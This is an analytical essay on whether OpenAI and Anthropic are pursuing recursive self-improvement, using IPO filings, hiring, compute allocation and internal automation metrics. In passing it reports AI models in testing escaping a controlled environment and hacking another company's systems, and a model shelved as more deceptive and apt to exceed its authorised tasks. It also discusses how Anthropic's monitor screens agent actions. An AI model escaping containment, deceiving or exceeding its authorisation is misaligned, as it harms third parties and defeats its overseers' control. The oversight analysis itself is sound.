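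The definition, as quoted, is about the speed of progress. A company could meet it through the middle form of RSI, in which people still choose the research directions and AI does enough of the remaining work to make progress much faster. "Imminently" therefore applies to a dramatic acceleration, and full RSI could still be some way off. Press reports described this acceleration as Anthropic's RSI threshold, which makes the quoted sentence sound like an announcement that AI will soon build its own successors.

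In the amendment, Anthropic also admits, according to 凤凰网's translation, that it has previously failed to notice promptly that its development had sped up a great deal, and that it might again find out only afterwards. Of everything reported from the filing, this is probably the hardest to dismiss as boilerplate, because it describes something that happened, is specific to Anthropic, and is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on careful measurement. It also weakens the reassurance that no current model has crossed the threshold, because the company has been late to notice such a change before.

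In its S-1A, Anthropic comes closer to ruling out full RSI than it did in June. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, if that becomes technically possible. Anthropic is also considering changes to its safety framework to keep humans in control of the work.

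In the Chinese translation, Anthropic "does not plan" to hand over the work, which is a statement of intention. The English wording that Hunt reports is weaker because it gives only Anthropic's expectation about what will be safe, which the company could revise if it came to think that full autonomy was safe. Even so, an investor who later learned that Claude was building its successors unsupervised would have grounds for complaint, while a reader of the June essay would not.

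### Whether "closing the loop" is the business plan

In the AI newsletter *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a much bolder conclusion from the October text. He writes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with RSI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it is aiming for RSI and that its commercial survival depends on achieving it, which would be far stronger evidence than anything in the essay.

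The passages that journalists have quoted support a weaker version. Anthropic tells investors that it uses AI to accelerate its own research. In the draft, it also wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. A company that must keep releasing better models, and has found that AI helps it build them faster, has a strong commercial reason to automate more of the work. But frequent releases don't necessarily require RSI, because a developer could also try to keep up by hiring more researchers or buying more compute.

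The significance of the phrase depends on which loop Anthropic means. In the June essay, Anthropic used it for full RSI, which it discussed conditionally ("If this happens"). In business writing, the phrase could as easily describe a commercial cycle in which revenue from better models pays for the compute to train even better ones. Nearly every frontier developer has a plan of that kind.

The amendment came five days after Mowshowitz published his reading, and it counts against the strongest version of that reading. Anthropic could hardly make full RSI its core plan while telling the same investors that it did not expect to be able to do it safely. The middle form avoids this problem because people would still supervise the work. The reported text therefore supports the claim that AI-accelerated research is part of how Anthropic intends to compete, but it does not establish that the company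 thinks it will lose without RSI.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Mowshowitz's from Anthropic's overall strategy. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and would then pause, use up its lead on alignment research, and finish the intelligence explosion. This plan could fit the amendment, since Anthropic might consider full autonomy unsafe now but expect the pause to make it safe.

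### The essay and the filing compared

| Subject | June essay | S-1, as amended in November |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI | Models write a growing share of the code and do more of the research, including safety research |
| Inherited flaws | Rare misalignment might compound as models build their successors | Flaws might pass to later models and be "difficult to detect or remediate" |
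| Nearness | Full RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration |
| Full RSI | A possible future, neither promised nor refused | Anthropic does not expect to be able to do it safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding |
| Slowing down | Probably good, if it could be done effectively | Only as an industry-wide measure, in Mowshowitz's reading |

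The two documents describe the same basic mechanism and the same main dangers. The filing is more candid about Anthropic's recent experience than the June essay, which contained neither the admission about unnoticed acceleration nor the expectation that the company would soon cross its own threshold. Some of this difference may reflect five months of progress.

The filing is softer on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. For example, in a sentence quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". The sentence doesn't specify who develops the AI, and a reader could easily conclude that a responsible company avoids the danger. In June, by contrast,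 the company wrote "we are delegating" and admitted how unsure it was about alignment.

This is partly because securities law protects people who buy shares, so a prospectus presents a catastrophe as a threat to their money. Anthropic accordingly warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is useful to shareholders, but people without shares who would suffer from the same incident learn little from it about how likely the incident is or what Anthropic would do to stop it.

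The Indian Express reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft, but did tell investors that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff. According to Anthropic's public blog, safety received 6% of the compute for AI R&D overall and 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D in a sample week in July. The figures cover only one week, which Anthropic chose.

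### SpaceX and OpenAI

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in a share offering in June. The same liability applied to its registration statement. But Musk gave his dates for fully automated AI development at a conference in March, and made his later predictions about SpaceX's models after the listing, when the legal protection for forecasts could apply. His dates are much more specific than Anthropic's "imminently", but they deserve less weight because he took less legal risk.

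OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing of its own in June. A company can keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so the draft adds nothing to the public evidence until then. A published prospectus would show whether OpenAI repeats to investors its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lawyers would want to remove the date, but a reasonable investor would want to know about a goal that the company says it directs its research toward.

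### Warnings as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they are bad. A warning that AI may soon speed up its own development fits the accusation, because investors can also read it as a sign that the product is about to get much better. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics will read the S-1 amendment this way, since an S-1 is a sales document as well as a disclosure.

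Anthropic arguably had no choice but to discuss losing control of AI in its October prospectus. It had discussed the subject publicly in June, so leaving it out would have given any future plaintiff evidence against the company. If its internal measurements pointed to a dramatic acceleration, that was very probably material too. Discussing a public warning from Anthropic's alignment lead, The State of AI also argues that banks selling shares do not want alarming headlines just before they present a company to investors, and that companies spend money suppressing them.

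The legal reply is only a partial answer to the charge. The law may require Anthropic to disclose a risk, but the company chooses how vividly to describe it and how often to repeat it. It also had more freedom outside the prospectus. Companies preparing an IPO limit their publicity because regulators can treat it as an unlawful early attempt to sell shares. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions for this reason, and when Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June, it said little beyond the fact that it had filed. Yet in September, while the company was preparing to sell shares, Amodei published a call to slow the improvement of AI models, which no disclosure rule required him to do.

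Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company offered them at $70 to $78 on November 10, eight days after the amendment, and they eventually priced at $83, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Buyers may have taken the prospect of acceleration as good news, dismissed the risk pages as boilerplate, or liked the revenue growth. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race toward greater AI autonomy, even though it concedes that safety may not keep up. He called that "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". The share price is a poor guide to those consequences because most of the people who would bear them were not buying shares.

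## How developers spend, hire and hold back

A company gives up revenue when it moves chips, researchers or a finished model from paying customers to its own research, so its conduct can reveal priorities that its statements leave vague. But much of what frontier developers do would look the same if they only wanted to sell coding tools. They would still buy enormous numbers of chips, have their engineers use coding agents all day, and want each model to write better code than the last.

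Stronger evidence comes from conduct that makes sense for a company pursuing RSI but much less sense for a software seller. A seller would have little reason to reserve scarce compute for experiments that AI agents choose and run, or to staff a team to automate AI research. It would also want to sell its best model as soon as possible, since each month it kept the model to itself would cost it money.

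### Where the compute goes

The amount of compute reserved for AI-directed experiments would be the best evidence, but outsiders can't see it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting of how much compute developers give to such experiments, or of how much of a model's improvement traces back to an AI's ideas. The paper adds that no *disclosed* system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, which leaves open whether undisclosed systems do. Companies are secretive enough about their work towards self-improving AI that Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, an October article in TIME, presented a report on it as "a rare look".

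There is some indirect evidence for OpenAI. In March 2026 the company made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years and combined its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to build one (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, envisioned "a whole research lab in a data center". A company that only sold coding tools would not need to organise several research programmes around replacing its own researchers, although better agents would also help it sell those tools.

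OpenAI does not spend everything on that goal, however. In September it announced that one of its internal models had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. It had started the experiment after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already done so, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. That same week Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was not prioritising mathematics. One experiment doesn't make mathematics a priority, but it suggests that rumours of a rival's success can lead OpenAI to divert compute from its official plan.

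Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents on research and engineering at any given time. That is a serious commitment to AI labour, but some of the engineering may be ordinary product work that any software company would automate.

### Hiring for the loop, and for its risks

OpenAI's hiring is firmer evidence. The company has advertised for its Recursive Self-Improvement team. Axios reported in August that it had also recruited a leader for its RSI work, Lilian Weng, who left Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company she co-founded. OpenAI would be unlikely to recruit someone of her standing for this role if it saw RSI only as a possible side effect of better coding tools.

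In May, OpenAI also offered up to $445,000 for a researcher to study and manage the risks of RSI, according to Shivam in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems*. The post was in Preparedness, the team responsible for severe risks from OpenAI's models. Shivam takes this kind of investment as a sign that companies expect the problem to arrive sooner rather than later. That seems right, but a company that feared reaching RSI by accident would also want to fill this post. The advertisement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI considers the danger real than that it wants RSI. OpenAI also has a separate team working to bring RSI about, which shows that it does want it.

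The number of staff the company assigns to each of these two jobs would be more informative than one salary. The evidence also mostly concerns OpenAI. Other developers may have people doing the same work under less explicit titles, so the lack of an "RSI team" elsewhere is only weak evidence that they aren't doing it.

### Models the public cannot use

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research at the company's invitation. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the next in August or September, and the last in September or October. All three were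 still unreleased when METR published its findings on November 5, and Anthropic's staff were already using internal models to speed up their research.

A gap between training and release is not suspicious in itself, because a developer has to test a new model, build safeguards and find enough chips to serve millions of customers. A model finished in October could easily remain unreleased in early November for those reasons. They are a weaker explanation for Model 2, which Anthropic had had for more than three months, but the company may have seen no point in launching it once a better model was nearly ready.

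METR's list also includes an unreleased model from 2022, when Anthropic's staff still wrote their own code, so Anthropic was withholding models before it had any automated research to use them for. A withheld model is evidence of RSI only if the company also uses it to help build the next one, as Anthropic was doing in 2026.

Limiting outside access to a model may well protect the public from misuse, but it does not slow RSI, which depends on what a developer's own researchers and agents can use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to uncover serious security flaws, only to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare (Anews, *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful*, 2026). OpenAI likewise restricted who could use the advanced hacking-related features of its Astra model at launch (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra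 model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

Withholding models also makes progress harder for outsiders to judge. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could make a case that Anthropic's pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Counting the internal models raised the estimate of its recent pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

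### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI provides the best-documented case of a developer slowing its own research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. On July 20 it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Staff reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but other research continued.

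A separate problem arose on August 7, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. The company required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. By August 18, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move there, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave as intended.

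OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security comes at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference (running trained models) it covers. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

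Accepting these costs suggests that OpenAI cares about more than speed, but it had selfish reasons to accept many of them. Its agents had attacked another business, which is especially bad for a company planning to sell shares, and had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI will interrupt research to deal with a security emergency. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same for a slower danger that had not yet embarrassed anyone, such as a gradual loss of understanding of its models.

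### Restricting one model moved the work elsewhere

OpenAI also reported that in the week after the August 7 restrictions, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, from a level that the July measures had already reduced. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

A 17.2% rise can nearly cancel a 59.2% fall because the other models started with much more compute. If Astra-class models started the week with 100 units, they lost 59.2, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. For that gain to be a 17.2% rise, the other models must have started with a little over 290 units. Astra-class work therefore started with about a quarter of the total, which fell by roughly 2%.

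OpenAI considers this pattern consistent with substitution, in which researchers who could no longer use the chips for Astra used them for other work. Anecdotal reports from staff, it says, fit this explanation. Developers have an incentive to reassign chips because idle ones still cost a great deal and research organisations have more ideas than they have the compute to test.

A government ban on further training of one dangerous model may not slow AI research much. The developer could have most of the same chips running other experiments within a week. Some of those experiments would probably help to build the next dangerous model, because researchers routinely test ideas on smaller models before using them on larger ones.

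The restriction may still have slowed progress, even though the chips stayed busy. Researchers presumably had reasons for wanting to use Astra, and their second-choice experiments may have taught them less. The data cover only one week of reinforcement learning at one company. Over several months, a restriction might have more effect if researchers ran out of worthwhile experiments to run on weaker models, or less if they reorganised their plans around it.

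It is also unclear what kind of work the restriction displaced. In the weeks before August 7, most of the Astra-class compute had gone to runs that tested the new safety and security measures, so some of the displaced work may have been safety work. OpenAI does not report how much of the extra compute for other models went to safety.

To avoid this problem, a rule would have to cover the developer's total research compute or specify how the developer could use compute that a restriction freed up. For example, the rule might reserve that compute for alignment research. OpenAI points towards the second option when it says that debates about the pace of AI should consider how best to use compute that comes under new controls.

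In November OpenAI published how much its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had improved over time, and proposed using this as another way to pace development, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Such a measure could track progress across all of a company's models, so the company could not evade it by switching from one model to another. But OpenAI's figures were for pretraining, and the compute that moved in August was for reinforcement learning. A developer could hold its models' perplexity steady while making them much more capable in the later stages of training.

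### Conditional on safety, or briefly interrupted?

Pachocki says that safety should limit speed. Kahn quotes him as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. If OpenAI operates this way, it will pursue RSI only as far as its safety work allows.

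The best evidence for this is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up the launch during a commercial race because of how the model behaved in testing, without a public emergency forcing it to.

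The release dates are also consistent with a less generous interpretation. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cyber risk, in early September, about four weeks after restricting it internally. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 19, when *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed it among the new releases, less than two months after the news that OpenAI had shelved the model's predecessor. Because a quick successor would be expected in either case, the dates alone cannot show whether the safety tests worked and engineers fixed the faults, or whether the company treated the tests as an obstacle and needed a second attempt to get past them.

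A developer that shelves a release can still use the model in its own research. On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while some insiders thought training should stop altogether. Stopping training would halt RSI, whereas restricting models to internal use would let developers use their most capable models to build successors, with fewer outsiders able to see what those models could do.

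Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. One reason, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that AI systems that do research inside a developer have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such a system could subtly influence later models.

Anthropic's conduct is also mixed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October. Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, so this isn't quite hypocrisy, but it does suggest that Anthropic was unwilling to stop before the others did.

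On balance, developers seem to have kept pursuing RSI with interruptions rather than waiting for safety. OpenAI did interrupt its work, and its reinforcement learning compute fell sharply in July. But a company whose pursuit of RSI depended on safety would sometimes have to stop research long enough to lose ground to a rival, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has clearly done so. Some of their own staff seem to doubt that companies can hold back alone. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. The signatories were probably more worried than their colleagues, but they also knew more than most outsiders about how close the work was to full automation.

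## What developers measure inside their own companies

Some of what those employees could see is now public. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude does, and OpenAI followed in September with figures on its coding agents. Both companies have since published more. The figures are mainly relevant to whether RSI is feasible, because they show how far AI R&D automation has progressed. Nearly all come from the companies' own logs, staff polls or AI graders. Many measure how much work the agents do, which is easier to measure than how much that work improves the next model.

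### Code and self-reported output at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure for production code may be slightly low, because the company cannot trace every line to its author and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

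Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how fast the company works. If Claude wrote every line and engineers spent all the time they saved on checking it, the share would be 100% but the company would move no faster. The amount of code each engineer merges is a closer measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Output had been flat for the company's first four years, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one obvious reason for padding. It still thinks the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code.

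Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on things other than code, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could finish twice as much research and would write only twice as much code, so these assumptions don't fit an eightfold rise. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher.

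The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. One commenter on Kwa's note describes how the assumption could fail. When code is easier to produce, a team can test many more product ideas, but it might find good ones only about as often as before. Much of the extra code would then come from failed attempts that nobody would previously have bothered to make.

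Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had earlier found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, but it considers the overall claim plausible.

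METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A poll of 130 people may have fixed the sample size problem. But respondents still have to imagine how they would have spent the same months without AI, and few of them have worked that way recently.

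Some of the extra output is also work that Anthropic would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would presumably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of research time. They are useful, but they probably did much less to bring forward the next model than the estimate suggests.

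### Amdahl's law

Coding is only part of AI research, so even a perfect measurement of how much faster people code would not show how much faster the research as a whole becomes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If the work that took a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

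If AI makes 80 days of work in a 100-day project 8 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 10, but the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 30 days, making it about 3.3 times faster overall. Even if AI did the 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most 5 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work becomes 4 times faster | 8 times faster | Instant |
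|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 5.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, the overall speedup depends mostly on how much of the work AI can't speed up. Anthropic puts direction-setting, the part it considers hardest to automate, at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were 5% and nothing else held the company back, AI could speed up the work by at most a factor of 20. But the company also has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and people can review only so much of Claude's code.

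A company can raise the limit by automating the bottleneck too, but it then has to trust the automation. Anthropic checked its automated reviewer against past failures of claude.ai and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so adding the reviewer to human review is an improvement. The result does not show that the reviewer could replace people, because the comparison left out the bugs that people had caught.

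Anthropic and outside researchers disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, which would mean about 40 times. Redwood, which researches AI safety, thinks 5 times would be enough, and it understands a model by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project to imply about 8 times. By Redwood's estimate, a fourfold gain would bring Anthropic most of the way to a doubled pace, so Redwood treats the figure as a startling claim that needs better evidence.

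### Tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic has also tested Claude on scored research tasks. It regularly tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model, using the same correctness checks each time. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

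The task stayed the same throughout, so the comparison between models is fairly sound. The 52-fold speedup is much less informative on its own. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, and even a 10% saving there could be worth more to Anthropic than making the practice code 52 times faster.

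The safety project that Anthropic gave to a group of Claude agents, published in April 2026, came closer to real research. The agents had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can study a small version of the problem by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and measuring how well the strong model performs.

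The score for this "weak-to-strong" task is the share of a gap that a method recovers. The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% on some test, a method that got the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, equivalent to 64.6% on the test in this example. The agents recovered 97%, equivalent to 79.4%.

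The agents shared findings, worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working an ordinary week would have put in about 80 hours between them, so the comparison does not show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. For a company with plenty of compute, the extra hours hardly matter, since $18,000 is a small price for a nearly complete solution.

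The more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were trying to raise a score, and they may have found methods that suited the particular models in the experiment. People had already turned the question into a score with a known floor and ceiling, which few research problems have. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can search for a solution once people have done that work, and weaker evidence that agents can find and frame the question themselves.

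### Choosing the next step

To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic went back to sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher's next step had sent the session off course for a while. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each one what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

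Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

But these were moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the test favored the models. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and in a footnote it reports the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had already been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

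The 20% has the opposite bias, since a strong move is hard to improve on and a suggestion that was only as good would not count as better. How often Claude would make a better choice than a researcher in a normal working day depends on how often researchers make mistakes. Assuming the two rates held for every decision, Claude's suggestion would be better more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' choices were mistakes. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that, so letting Mythos Preview make all the decisions would probably have made the research worse.

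It could still help as an adviser if researchers could tell when to listen to it. But people rarely recognize a detour while they are taking it, and Anthropic identified the detours only afterwards.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either rate because the moments stayed the same while the models changed. The low score on the second set also shows that Claude, as the judge, did not simply prefer whatever another Claude had written. However, the judge knew how each session ended, which a researcher choosing what to try next would not know.

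### How much of the work Claude "leads"

In September Anthropic proposed three measurements that it intends to publish regularly: how much AI R&D Claude performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its compute. For the first, it built an index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy in its AI R&D by level. At level 3, "collaborates", Claude does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it gets only a broad instruction and does most of the task itself while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5, full autonomy. Mint puts the share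 Claude led in February at less than 1%, and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* puts it at 1% in March.

The word "leads" overstates Claude's role. A researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run crashed, read its explanation and accept the fix. Claude would count as leading that task, even though the researcher decided it was worth doing and judged the result. So the 26% measures progress in the middle form of RSI.

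The rise was fast partly because of how the scale is divided into levels. If Claude could do just under half of a certain kind of task by itself in March and just over half in August, that small improvement could move every task of that kind from level 3 to level 4. The figure for level 4 was close to zero in March, and a similar jump could happen at the next boundary, so a figure of zero at level 5 is less reassuring than it looks.

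Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Another problem is that the percentage depends on how one weights very different tasks. A hundred small debugging jobs leave far more traces on Slack than one decision to change a model's architecture, but the decision may matter more to the next model.

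The second measurement concerns how much supervision the word "leads" implies. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before they carry it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system checks the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

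With some 30,000 agents running at once, people could hardly read much more than that. But the low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents nearly always behave well or that the monitor misses much of what they do wrong. To find out which, Anthropic would have to plant bad behaviour and report how often the monitor caught it.

In the third measurement, safety accounted for 6% of AI R&D compute during one week of July. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic called this figure conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally.

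### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI mainly measures its agents' work by time. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total was still lower than the humans'.

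Hours worked are a poor measure of what people achieve and a worse one of what agents achieve. An agent that works all night logs a full workday whether it solves the problem or spends the time on a hopeless approach. OpenAI's spending figures have the same weakness. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By October, OpenAI put these figures at $2,400 and $23,000. It calculates them from the prices it charges customers, so they measure use, not what the company pays.

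Other September figures relate more directly to research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and that one team had closed its human-staffed support sessions because agents now did the troubleshooting. OpenAI also acquired more compute in the same period, which alone would allow more experiments. The company cautioned that such numbers are easier to collect than to interpret.

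OpenAI also sorted its agents' activity into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Activity grew in all six between January and August, but writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use, and high-level planning remained rare. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once, though the count doesn't distinguish quick clarifications from rescues. The rarity of planning and the frequency of intervention are still the most useful findings in the September data for judging how far off full RSI is, because full RSI requires agents to plan the research and finish it unaided.

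In November OpenAI reported that agents' estimated rate of finishing tasks unaided had risen between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. This weakness matters because reinforcement learning depends heavily on such environments.

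The rise in success rates since March may not accurately reflect how much the models improved, because OpenAI's staff could have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models got better. The rates understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned what agents are good at and stopped assigning other tasks.

OpenAI also asked its specialists where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to iXBT, researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training said people had come up with all of them, although models had helped carry them out. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another was confident of still being better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but not at all confident that this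 would last.

In a separate survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, to avoid relying on how productive people feel. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that respondents think agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive, since 0.6 times 1.7 is roughly 1. If each additional person adds less than the last, the implied gain is smaller. Either figure is far below the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. However, the question was still hypothetical, and some respondents may have assumed that they would fall back on older agents rather than none.

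OpenAI says its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". That is fair, because a company would have reason to measure something it feared. But the disclaimer covers only the reporting, and the evidence that OpenAI is aiming for RSI comes from its dated targets, its hiring and its chief scientist's essay.

### Activity, progress and who does the grading

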